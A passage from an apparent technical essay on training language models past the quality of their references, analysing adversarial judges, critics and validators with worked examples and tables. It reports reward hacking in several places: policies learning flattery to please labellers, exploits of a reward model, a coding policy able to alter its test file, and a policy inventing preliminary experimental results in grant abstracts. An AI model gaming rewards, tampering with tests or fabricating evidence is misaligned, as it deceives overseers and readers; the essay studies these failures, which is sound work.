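For factual writing, Wu and colleagues used 170 people with Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. During training, the policy wrote ten biographies of each person, and the critic named four suspected errors in each biography. The validator first checked that the disputed claim appeared in the sentence the critic had pointed to, so that the critic couldn't invent mistakes, and then checked the claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. FactScore measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

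| Training signal | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore | Validator checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
| Check of every claim | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Check of the critic's suspicions | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's version had the highest FactScore and used less than a fifth of the checks. But the training and the test used the same kind of Wikipedia check, so any mistake in that check would have raised both the reward and the final score.

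The programming experiment is a better test, because the final scores came from separate public benchmarks. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write reference programs and kept those that passed the dataset's existing tests. The validator ran each of the critic's test inputs on the reference program and the policy's program and compared the outputs. Training this way on 2,000 problems raised the average benchmark score from 50.8 to 53.2 for the base version of the model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Training with ordinary unit tests on about 22,000 problems produced scores of 52.3 and 55.9.

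The instruction-tuned policy thus ended up slightly better than the model that had written its reference programs. It didn't necessarily beat the references, because the filter had removed the failures from them. The validator used the references only to find the right output, so a shorter or more robust program could win, whereas an origin judge would have rewarded programs that looked like the references. Reference programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave almost the same average, 56.5.

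In one of the paper's examples, the task was to resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with blank pixels, but the policy's program returned a completely blank canvas. Before training, the critic proposed an empty canvas as the test, which the faulty program would pass. After training, it proposed a small canvas with every pixel filled, which revealed that the program had erased the drawing.

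Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system. When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, the FactScore of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.619 to 0.607, so the contest didn't help without a quality signal. A frozen critic led to a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a critic that kept learning. But the policy reached that score partly by making fewer claims, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6. A validator that checks only for false claims doesn't penalise the policy for leaving out true ones.

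### Scores that survive a perfect match

Suppose a policy's answers have come to match the reference answers exactly, with qualities 0, 1 and 2 in proportions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An origin judge can no longer tell the two apart, but a judge trained on ratings still scores each answer by the share of raters who approve of it. The approval rates below are invented for illustration.

| Quality of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
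|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin judge's score at a perfect match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not determined |
| Share of raters who approve | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Approval relative to the policy's average of 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The next update makes the quality-2 answer more likely and the quality-0 answer less likely, and the policy moves above the human average.

In Wu and colleagues' biography experiment, the validator still rejected about 40 percent of the learning critic's suspicions in round 16. If "rejected" means that the claim turned out to be false, the critic was still finding real errors for the policy to correct. With the frozen critic, the figure had dropped to about 19 percent, because the policy had learned to avoid what that critic usually noticed.

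A quality judge can reward only answers that the policy produces. If the policy has learned to match the references and no longer produces the superhuman answer, that answer's approval rate of 0.9 has no effect. The main starting policy gives that answer one time in twenty, so training on quality from the start would probably find it. Training a policy to imitate people first and improve on them later may therefore remove some of the best answers before anyone has rated them. Combining the two signals, as Damani and colleagues do, doesn't fully avoid this, since a correct answer that no person would write can still receive very little reward.

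### The limit moves to the labeller

With quality labels instead of origin labels, the labeller's judgement limits the model, rather than the human answers. This is an improvement because people can often recognise better answers than they can write, and even a mediocre labeller can help. If a labeller's scores correlate at only 0.5 with quality, picking the highest-scored of ten answers from a perfect imitator gains about 0.77 standard deviations in quality on average, half of what a perfectly reliable judge would gain. An answer at that level is better than about 78 percent of human answers.

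That calculation assumes the labellers' errors are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. If labellers consistently overrate a flattering tone, every round of training selects for flattery as well as quality. Once the policy has made all the improvements the labellers can see, flattery may be the only way left to raise its score.

Syed and Schapire's guarantee has the same weakness. Say the designers add length to accuracy and clarity because they believe longer answers are better, and the expert scores 0.5 on length. The only alternative to copying the expert is a policy that averages 0.8 on accuracy, 0.7 on clarity and 0.9 on length. It beats the expert by 0.1 on accuracy, 0.1 on clarity and 0.4 on length, so the learner chooses it. But if readers give accuracy and clarity a weight of 0.25 each and length a weight of −0.5, their approval falls by 0.15. Adding negated length as another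 feature, as Syed and Schapire advise in cases of doubt, would prevent this, but the learner would then go back to copying the expert and lose the gains in accuracy and clarity.

A stronger model used as the labeller can still miss what people see. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, people disagreed with it in 83 percent of cases, while the judge Llama 3 405B did so in only 24 percent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model judge had to give the same verdict with the answers in both orders. The two models also belong to the same family and may share blind spots. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts could have kept most of these exploits.

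### Who could label considered approval

A validator can look up a date or run a program, but it can't look up what people would approve of after long reflection. Abbeel and Ng describe a smaller version of this problem in driving. They suggest that the true reward might be the driver's "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but hard to write as a function of what the car is doing.

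The one-sided game helps somewhat because it doesn't require anyone to know the weights. Two people who disagree about how much honesty matters compared with kindness may still agree that more of either is better if nothing else changes. If reflection would change only these weights, we can know without carrying it out that a policy whose answers are both more honest and kinder than the ones people write would earn more approval afterward, whatever weights people settled on.

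The supposition is strong. Reflection can also reverse the direction of a feature, as when someone who valued deference to authority comes to distrust it. It can add considerations that weren't on the list, and Syed and Schapire's guarantee weakens as the listed features capture less of the true reward. People also have to measure the features, and deciding whether advice is honest may take nearly as much judgement as deciding whether it is good.

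Careful people could also take the validator's place. The critic would raise a few specific objections to an answer, and a panel with plenty of time would decide whether they were sound. This would save the panel time, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims and Wu and colleagues' critic picked out four. It should work best for objections that a reader can confirm, such as "this advice ignores the patient's allergy". An objection such as "this advice is unjust" leads back to the original disagreement. The critic would also be rewarded for convincing the panel, so it might learn to raise objections that merely sound right, and checking that the disputed sentence exists wouldn't prevent that.

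A panel could instead rate whole answers for a value judge to learn from. The hardest cases would be unusual answers that one judge rates highly and another rates poorly, since these include both exploits and real improvements. Bukharin and colleagues automatically label such answers as bad. They mention a 2016 proposal by Amodei and colleagues to search for cases where the reward model and human annotators disagree, but consider it too expensive and difficult. The panel's ratings of these unusual answers may be the labels most worth paying for if the value judge is supposed to recognise answers better than any person has written. However, a panel can approve only of improvements its members can understand.

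## The view that different references or counterexamples can raise the ceiling

Origin labels don't require anyone to rate the policy's answers. A designer can keep that advantage by leaving the labels alone and changing what the judge compares. One way is to use references that are better than ordinary human writing. Another is to add counterexamples, extra answers that the judge learns to score low alongside the policy's own. The equilibrium proof allows both. It shows that the policy approaches whatever references it is given, but matches them exactly only if the current policy wrote every answer on the other side of the comparison.

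### Choosing and editing human answers

The simplest way to get better references is to pick the best human answers before training. In the four-answer example, people write answers of quality 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for a mean of 1.0. Suppose two people answer each prompt and a reliable rater keeps the better answer. The references then have quality 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.04, 0.6 and 0.36, and a policy that matches them averages 1.32. If ten people answer each prompt, the mean rises to 1.89.

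The extra quality comes from the rater, so this brings quality labels back. But the rater only has to judge a fixed set of answers once, and the policy's new answers still need no ratings. The policy also can't search for the rater's mistakes, because the rater never sees its answers. (A rater who overvalues long answers will still fill the references with long ones, and the policy will learn to be long-winded.)

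Unlike selection, editing can add an answer that nobody originally wrote. Suppose editors turn one in ten of the quality-2 answers into the quality-3 answer, which no one had managed unaided. The references' mean quality rises only from 1.0 to 1.02, but the best judge now scores the quality-3 answer 0.286 instead of 0 against the main starting policy, and at equilibrium the policy gives that answer 2 percent of the time.

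### Answers from a stronger model

A stronger model can write the references instead. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes one such method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's output, and here the researchers had only the larger model's text, not its probabilities. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A smaller model was warmed up on these answers, then trained for two more passes through the data against a pairwise judge that kept learning.

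In the evaluation, GPT-4o answered each question and then scored the other model's answer against its own. A score of 50 means the two answers were rated equal. The table gives the scores on four sets of test questions.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, source of the references | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before this training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
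| Qwen2.5-14B after supervised fine-tuning | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GAD | 50.8 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter student scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than GPT-5-Chat on all four sets, although a perfect imitator would only have equalled it. This is weak evidence that the student had become the better model, because the measure barely separates the two. Even before training, the student was never more than 1.7 points behind. The researchers also kept the version of each student that GPT-4o scored highest, provided its answers weren't too long, which gave the students an advantage GPT-5-Chat didn't have. Human annotators preferred the 14-billion-parameter GAD student to the fine-tuned one in 68 percent of cases and the reverse in 24 percent, but they did not compare the GAD student with GPT-5-Chat.

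The students' improvement came from GPT-5-Chat, and so ultimately from whatever had made GPT-5-Chat good. This helps someone training a small model, but not a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

GAD does show why someone might want to keep updating an origin judge during training. The researchers also trained a student against a frozen version of the judge. After about 300 steps, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. When the judge kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

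Imitating a stronger model can also prepare a policy for training on quality. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. They collected problems that strong models had failed every time, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write detailed solutions, and used a language model to filter out the incorrect ones. They trained the policy with supervised fine-tuning, then adversarial training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One judge compared the policy's image descriptions with those in the references, and another compared the reasoning.

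Adding the adversarial stage raised average accuracy by 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 6.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Imitating the references first can train the model out of good answers before a later stage can reward them, but here the benefits evidently outweighed that loss. Only the last stage could take the policy beyond its references, because only that stage rewarded correct answers whether or not they resembled the references.

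### References from the policy's own successes

The policy can supply its own references if someone picks out its best answers. The main starting policy gives the superhuman answer one time in twenty. If a reliable rater repeatedly picks the best of ten answers from this policy, the superhuman answer makes up 40 percent of the chosen set, and the set's mean quality is 2.05, higher than the best human answer. When these are the references, the best judge at telling them apart from the starting policy's answers scores the superhuman answer 0.889. The labels still record only where each answer came from, but a judge trained on them now rewards the superhuman answer instead of penalising it.

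*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) chooses references by checking final answers instead of using a rater. The policy writes several step-by-step solutions to each of 160,000 questions, most of them mathematical. Solutions that reach the right answer become references, and the researchers regularly remove poor ones and add newly discovered solutions. The judge, built like the one in AIRL, learns to tell individual steps in the references from those in the policy's current solutions. The policy's reward combines the judge's scores with a direct reward for reaching the right answer.

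A short calculation shows what such a judge would learn in the ideal case. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the references are a fresh sample of its correct solutions. Each correct solution is then 1/p times as common among the references as among the policy's answers, so the best judge's score is

D* = (1/p) / (1/p + 1) = 1/(1 + p)

for every correct solution and 0 for every wrong one. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a correct solution scores 0.99. The origin label has become a label for correctness, and the judge is reduced to guessing only when the policy always succeeds. Jin and colleagues' store also holds older solutions, so their judge would follow this rule only roughly.

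Their training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 48.9 to 57.5, about level with GPT-4o's 57.0. A model of similar size trained to imitate solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.2. The direct reward contributed to the gain, so the judge accounts for only part of it. In both signals, the improvement in quality comes from checking the final answers. Problems that the policy never solves add nothing to the store, and solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning are still added.

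Questions of value have no such check, but people could do the selecting, or write references with the policy's help. In Christiano's proposal, for example, people demonstrate tasks with AI assistance, and a policy learns to imitate the assisted person. The policy then assists people in the next round, so the references improve each time. Each round can add only what the person and the assistant achieve together beyond the previous references.

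These amplified references also weaken the protection against reward hacking. An answer stuffed with flattering phrases scores low when people write the references unaided, because people seldom write like that. If people instead select references from the policy's answers, they don't have to check every answer it gives in training, but an answer that fools them becomes a reference, and the judge keeps rewarding the policy for producing more like it.

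### Self-play against an earlier copy

An influential method from 2024 kept its references fixed, and its inventors named this as a limitation. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call the method SPIN. One language model serves as both policy and judge. In each round, the old copy of the model, π_old, answers the prompts for which there are references. The new copy, π_new, scores an answer by

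f(y) = β · log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)),

and trains to score each reference above the old copy's answer to the same prompt. It therefore becomes more likely to write the references and less likely to write what the old copy wrote. The new copy then takes the old one's place, and the next round begins.

Chen and colleagues prove that this process can stop only when the model's distribution equals the references'. With the usual logistic loss, an ideal round gives

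π_new ∝ π_old · (ρ / π_old)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the model reaches the references in a single round, and at β = 2, it moves to the geometric average of the references and its old distribution. At β = 0.5, it overshoots to ρ²/π_old, which has a mean quality of 1.40 in the four-answer example. Reusing the residual reward can produce the same distribution. But another round with β = 0.5 returns the three human answers to their starting proportions.

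Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the references. Its average on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80 in the first round, to 62.12 in the second, and to 63.16 after two more. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one percent. One would expect gains to shrink this way as a model approaches a fixed target, but benchmark scores don't measure how closely it matched the references.

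Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that a fixed distribution of human data "inherently imposes a ceiling" and suggest a changing target as a way past it. But their references came from a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the ceiling in this experiment was the quality of an older chatbot's answers, not of human writing.

From the second round on, half of the answers that the model learned to score low came from the previous round. The theorem covers only answers by the latest copy of the model. Older answers change where training is heading for as long as they differ from the latest ones.

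### Subtracting a worse distribution

Suppose that a share λ of the answers labelled as the policy's really come from a fixed source, such as an old model, that gives answer y with probability q(y). The rest come from the current policy. The judge then compares the references with the mixture

n(y) = (1 − λ) · π(y) + λ · q(y).

The equilibrium proof still works with n in place of π. The divergence that the policy minimises is zero only when n = ρ, and solving for π gives

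π(y) = (ρ(y) − λ · q(y)) / (1 − λ),

provided that this isn't negative for any answer. The policy settles beyond the references, on the side away from q. The reason is that the counterexamples already supply some of the bad answers on the policy's side of the comparison, so the policy has to give fewer of them for the two sides to balance.

The table shows the result for counterexamples that are worse than the average human answer, with λ = 0.25.

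| Quality of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References ρ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Counterexamples q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Best judge's score if π = ρ | 0.4 | 0.522 | 0.571 | not determined | |
| Policy at equilibrium | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0 | 1.2 |

A policy that matches the references still gets higher scores for better answers, so it keeps improving until its mean quality reaches 1.2. Where the formula applies, the gain is λ/(1 − λ) times the difference in mean quality between the references and the counterexamples. Here the gain is one third of 0.6, or 0.2.

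A larger share of counterexamples pushes the policy further. Above λ = 1/3, the formula would give the worst answer a negative probability, so the policy gives it zero probability and balances the others as well as possible.

| Share of counterexamples λ | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
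| 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

In theory, a judge trained only on origin labels can lead a policy to give the best human answer every time. But the policy never gives the superhuman answer, because the references don't contain it. A very large λ would also be risky in practice. At λ = 0.9, only one in ten of the low-scored examples comes from the current policy, so the judge would be slow to learn about any new trick the policy finds.

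Counterexamples raise the equilibrium mean quality only if they are worse than the references. If they came from the alternative starting policy, whose mean quality is 1.95, a share of λ = 0.25 would lower the equilibrium mean to 0.88. The subtraction also applies to each habit separately. If typing errors appeared in 10 percent of human answers but only 1 percent of the counterexamples, the same share would raise the policy's error rate to 13 percent.

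Choosing suitable counterexamples therefore requires judging quality, though this may take little effort. If raters collect only answers of quality 0 and these make up a fifth of the low-scored examples, the policy ends up with probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 for the three human answers. Deleting the quality-0 answers from the references would give the same result, but with counterexamples nobody has to find the bad answers among the references, because a separate sample of typically bad human writing is enough.

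### What researchers have done with extra negatives

The subtraction has a precedent in image generation. In *Difference-Seeking Generative Adversarial Network*, Sung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) trained a generator towards the difference between two distributions to produce examples unlike the ordinary training data. The calculations above apply this idea to the quality of a language model's answers, and they are derived from the equilibrium proof, not from experiments.

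Some researchers add counterexamples without intending to move the end point. *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021) trains an image judge to give low scores to deliberately damaged photographs, such as ones cut into squares and shuffled. The paper proves that the generator still ends up at the real distribution if none of the counterexamples could be real data. The subtraction formula explains why. If people never write the counterexamples, ρ is zero wherever q is positive, so there is nothing to subtract. Gibberish may therefore help a judge learn faster, but it can't raise the limit on a policy's average quality. To raise that limit, the counterexamples must include bad answers that people do write.

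Sinha and colleagues measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, using jigsaws as counterexamples reduced the distance from 18.64 to 12.61. Using pictures with Gaussian noise instead gave 18.72, so counterexamples that differ too obviously from real data seem to do little to improve the judge.

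The distance rose to 124.32 when mirror images served as counterexamples. Sinha and colleagues explain that a mirrored photograph is still a plausible photograph, so the theorem's assumption fails. But the subtraction formula can't explain such a large effect, because if mirror images are as common as the originals, q equals ρ and the formula gives π = ρ. The judge may instead have learned which way each training photograph faced, which is possible only because the data are finite. A language-model judge with one reference per prompt could go wrong in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues left language to future work, and they treat overlap between counterexamples and real data as something to avoid rather than a way to steer the generator.

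In September 2026, Ma and colleagues extended the reuse of old negatives to language models. They repeated the GAD set-up with two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but drew half of each judge's training comparisons from a pool of recent ones. The pool is meant to keep the judge able to detect a fault that the policy has temporarily stopped showing. Averaged over four question sets, the students scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with GAD, depending on the student and on which of three models marked the answers. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, marker and question set, though Ma and colleagues warn that these aren't independent tests.

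They show that the pool changes the best judge's score from log(ρ/π) to log(ρ/n), but they treat the change as a bias to keep small and don't mention that it can move the policy's end point. It probably didn't move the end point in their experiment, because the pool covers only about the last 16 of up to 748 training steps. If the policy settled, the pool would soon fill with its answers, q would equal π, and the end point would again be the references.

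The judge's accuracy also suggests that steadier rewards could explain the gain. In the run that Ma and colleagues analysed, accuracy varied less from step to step with the pool and fell below 50 percent once instead of six times. It averaged about 90 percent with or without the pool, so the policy was still far from matching the references, and where training would settle hardly mattered. Testing the subtraction would require keeping a fixed set of poor answers in the comparison until training settled, and then checking whether the policy's quality exceeded that of the references.

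### Beating each member of a crowd

The references in these examples come from many people, and a policy that matches all of them together has the average quality of the group. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a policy can never do better than the best member of the group. It also shows that changing how the policy chooses its answers after training can make it better than that member.

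The change is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable option. Suppose three chess players each handle two of three kinds of position well and always blunder in the third, which is different for each player. Each player finds the right move two thirds of the time, and so does a model that copies them in equal shares. But in every kind of position, two of the three players choose the right move, so a model that always picks the most common move is never wrong.

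Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models that learned chess from the written moves of games on the website Lichess. The models received neither the board nor the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the group's vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

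A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who does. They claim only that low temperature removes errors, not that it produces solutions beyond a human expert.

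The effect could also help a student beat a single stronger model, since Zhang and colleagues prove that it works for a single expert that makes random errors. Ma and colleagues' students always chose the most probable next token, while the GPT-5-Chat answers they learned from were sampled. If a student trained this way narrowly beats its references, part of its lead may come from how it picks tokens rather than from its training with the judge.

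Lowering the temperature has to wait until after adversarial training. If the policy always gave the most common human answer while the judge was still being trained, the judge would learn to tell the policy's answers from human ones, which vary more. In the four-answer example, a low temperature wouldn't help at any stage, because the most common answer has quality 1. The policy would give that answer every time and still average 1.0.

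For questions of value, the benefit of a low temperature depends on whether people's mistakes are random or shared. If their hurried answers are noisy versions of what they would approve of after reflection, a low temperature should bring the policy closer to their considered view. But if 60 percent of them share a prejudice that reflection would remove, the policy would go from expressing it in 60 percent of its answers to all of them.

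## Does a judge trained on origin learn anything about quality?

The equilibrium proof describes where training ends, but not what the policy learns along the way. A policy that starts worse than its references could improve a great deal before reaching that point, but only if the judge rewards the qualities that make the references better. Some researchers expect an origin judge to pick up surface cues, because it only has to tell two sources apart and the easiest differences to detect are usually length, formatting and favourite words. Others expect it to move on to deeper differences once the policy has removed the superficial ones.

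Concern about surface cues has already influenced how people build judges. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports that Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained their judge to distinguish a model's answers before supervised fine-tuning from its answers afterward, instead of distinguishing human answers from the model's, so that the judge would be less likely to learn who wrote each answer.

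Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that, with a capable judge, the contest becomes a curriculum that leads from formatting to whatever makes the references good. They agree that one would naturally expect the contest to stay superficial, but once the policy has matched a surface feature, that feature no longer helps the judge, which then has to find some other difference.

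### The curriculum in numbers

Suppose 80 percent of human answers and 50 percent of the policy's answers are correct. Bullet points appear in 10 percent of human answers and 90 percent of the policy's, and formatting is unrelated to correctness. The table shows the best judge's scores at the start, after the policy has matched human formatting, and after it has also become correct 90 percent of the time.

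| Answer | At the start | Formatting matched | Formatting matched, policy 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain prose | 0.935 | 0.615 | 0.471 |
| Wrong, plain prose | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| Correct, bullet points | 0.151 | 0.615 | 0.471 |
| Wrong, bullet points | 0.043 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 65% | 55% |

At the start, a wrong answer in plain prose scores far higher than a correct one with bullet points, so the policy gains most by dropping the bullet points. Once it has, correctness is the only difference left. The score gap between correct and wrong answers grows from at most 0.15 to 0.33, and the policy can now raise its reward only by making fewer mistakes. This supports the curriculum argument, provided the judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If it can't, its accuracy falls to 50 percent as soon as the formatting matches, and the policy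 stays wrong half the time.

In the last column, something else, such as a verifiable reward, has made the policy more accurate than people. The best judge then scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. The curriculum can therefore improve the policy's correctness only up to the references' level.

### Reference answers as the only reward

Bou and colleagues at Edison Scientific call their method reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). The policy reasons in writing and then gives an answer. A separate language model, the judge, sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning, and outputs A for a reference answer or B for one from the policy. The policy's reward is the probability the judge gives to A. The reward doesn't use a program to check correctness, but answers in the wrong format get zero. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, the researchers skip most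 of the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, 90 percent for one task and 75 percent for the others.

They tried this on five tasks, three of which have answers that a program can check. They used the program only to measure the results. In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it edits a small program so that three or four given numbers combine to reach a target. In the third, it works out a molecule's chemical formula from a SMILES string, which describes the molecule's structure as a line of text. The table gives percentages of the maximum score. (In Countdown-Code, a readable program that fails earns partial credit.)

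| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Verifiable reward times judge's score | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Judge alone, same size as the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Judge alone, largest tried | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With a large enough judge, training on origin labels worked about as well as training with a verifiable reward, where a program checks every answer. The judge's lead on the first two tasks is within the margins of error, which are about ±2 points. The researchers also trained longer with the judge alone than with the verifiable reward, and reported each method's best result on the evaluation questions. Even so, a judge that had learned only surface cues could not have led to these scores, because a product or a formula has hardly any style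 to copy.

We can learn little about judges from the very low score of supervised fine-tuning on multiplication. The fine-tuned model learned from answers alone and had to give each product without writing out any working, which is extremely hard for a small model, while the policies trained by reinforcement learning could reason first. On the chemistry task, where reasoning may matter less, supervised fine-tuning beat every other method by a wide margin, so adversarial training isn't always the best way to learn from good references.

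The size of the judge made a large difference. On multiplication, the policy reached about 86 percent with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. With judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it nearly matched the result from the verifiable reward after 2,000 steps and fully matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy came close to the verifiable reward's result, and with a 32-billion-parameter judge it slightly exceeded that result within 4,000 steps, though the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters.

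### Close to guessing, but still informative

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy approached 50 percent, but its scores still tended to be higher for answers with smaller errors. These findings are compatible because a judge's accuracy can fall almost to chance well before its scores stop being useful. As in the calculation for AIRL-S, the best judge scores the correct product 1/(1 + p) and every wrong one 0, where p is the policy's accuracy. When p is 0.949, the correct product scores 0.513. This judge would identify an answer's source only about 53 percent of the time, because nearly all of the policy's answers are identical to the references, but it would still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

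An ideal judge would score every wrong product 0, so the link between the score and the size of the error must come from the judge's limitations. The judge has to answer in one step, without working out the product, and presumably estimates how plausible the number looks. This gives near misses partial credit, which may help the policy. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, a checking program gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. On the chemistry task, Bou and colleagues found that rewards differed within many more groups of attempts with the judge than with the verifiable reward, and they suggest that this is why the policy learned faster with the judge.

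### When the references are always correct

In all three tasks the reference answers are correct, so a policy that matches them gets full marks. Origin labels then carry almost the same information as quality labels, as they did for the café owner while her grandmother's cakes were always better. The experiments show that an origin judge can learn quality when the references are better than the policy's answers. They can't show what happens when the policy becomes better than its references, because the references in these tasks can't be improved on.

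The judge also had some help. For multiplication, its instructions described the reference answers as exact products, and for Countdown-Code, they listed the rules for a valid solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code references, and a program discarded any that failed its checks. The researchers therefore used a verifier once, before training, but the policy never received a reward from it.

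In Countdown-Code, the policy could cheat by altering the file that tests its solution. Bou and colleagues saw little of this cheating. But they told the judge whether each answer had altered the test file, which no reference answer did, so the judge didn't have to discover the cheating on its own.

The judge's accuracy on Countdown-Code stayed above chance throughout. Most of these puzzles have several correct solutions, and Bou and colleagues suggest that the policy's solutions may have differed from the reference solutions. If so, the judge was probably marking down some correct solutions because they were written differently. An origin judge would treat a better but unfamiliar answer the same way.

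### Abstracts about oysters and invented findings

The other two tasks have no right answers. In one, Bou and colleagues asked the policy for a plausible research abstract, without naming a field, and gave the judge 5,000 real abstracts from biology and medicine as references. The policy learned to write almost entirely about biomedical subjects. Its abstracts became less varied at first, then returned to about their original level of variety.

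For comparison, they trained another policy against a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw a real abstract beside each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward kept rising, but at the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the two judges also differed in other ways. Haiku had never trained on the reference abstracts, and it compared pairs and gave a reward of 1 or 0, while the co-trained judge gave a probability for a single abstract. The co-trained judge's success doesn't show much about quality either, because it taught the policy which topics people in the collection wrote about, not how to write about them well.

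The last task was to write an abstract for a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. The researchers showed people who had a biomedical doctorate, or were studying for one, a real abstract and a generated one with the same title, and asked which was generated. They asked five large language models the same question. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each group chose wrongly.

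| Source of the generated abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before RAL | 44 | at most 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 0 |
| Policy after RAL | 55 | 35 |

The margin of error for the trained policy is 9 points with people and 8 with language models, so its result with people is consistent with the 50 percent expected of a perfect imitator. The language models could still tell its abstracts from real ones more often than not. The untrained policy already fooled people 44 percent of the time, which makes the improvement with them less striking.

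The table mostly measures how typical an abstract looks. If it measured quality, a 32-billion-parameter model without special training would be a better grant writer than Claude Opus 5, which is hard to believe. The larger commercial models probably have a recognisable style that is mostly unrelated to how good their research plans are.

Bou and colleagues looked at some of the abstracts and found changes that go beyond style. The arguments in later abstracts were more coherent, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings, aims designed to test those hypotheses, and experiments to rule out other explanations. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered while its accuracy on old ones stayed high, as one would expect if the policy kept coming to resemble the references in new ways and the judge kept adapting.

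However, the policy was given only a title, so it had no findings to report. It nevertheless wrote in one abstract that a new treatment for kidney injury had worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in clinical development. Real applicants cite preliminary results that they have, and readers value those results as evidence. The judge could not check whether an experiment had taken place, so it could reward only the appearance of evidence. The policy had learned more than surface cues, but part of what it had learned was to make things up convincingly. For future work, Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real results.

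### Choosing among answers from the same source

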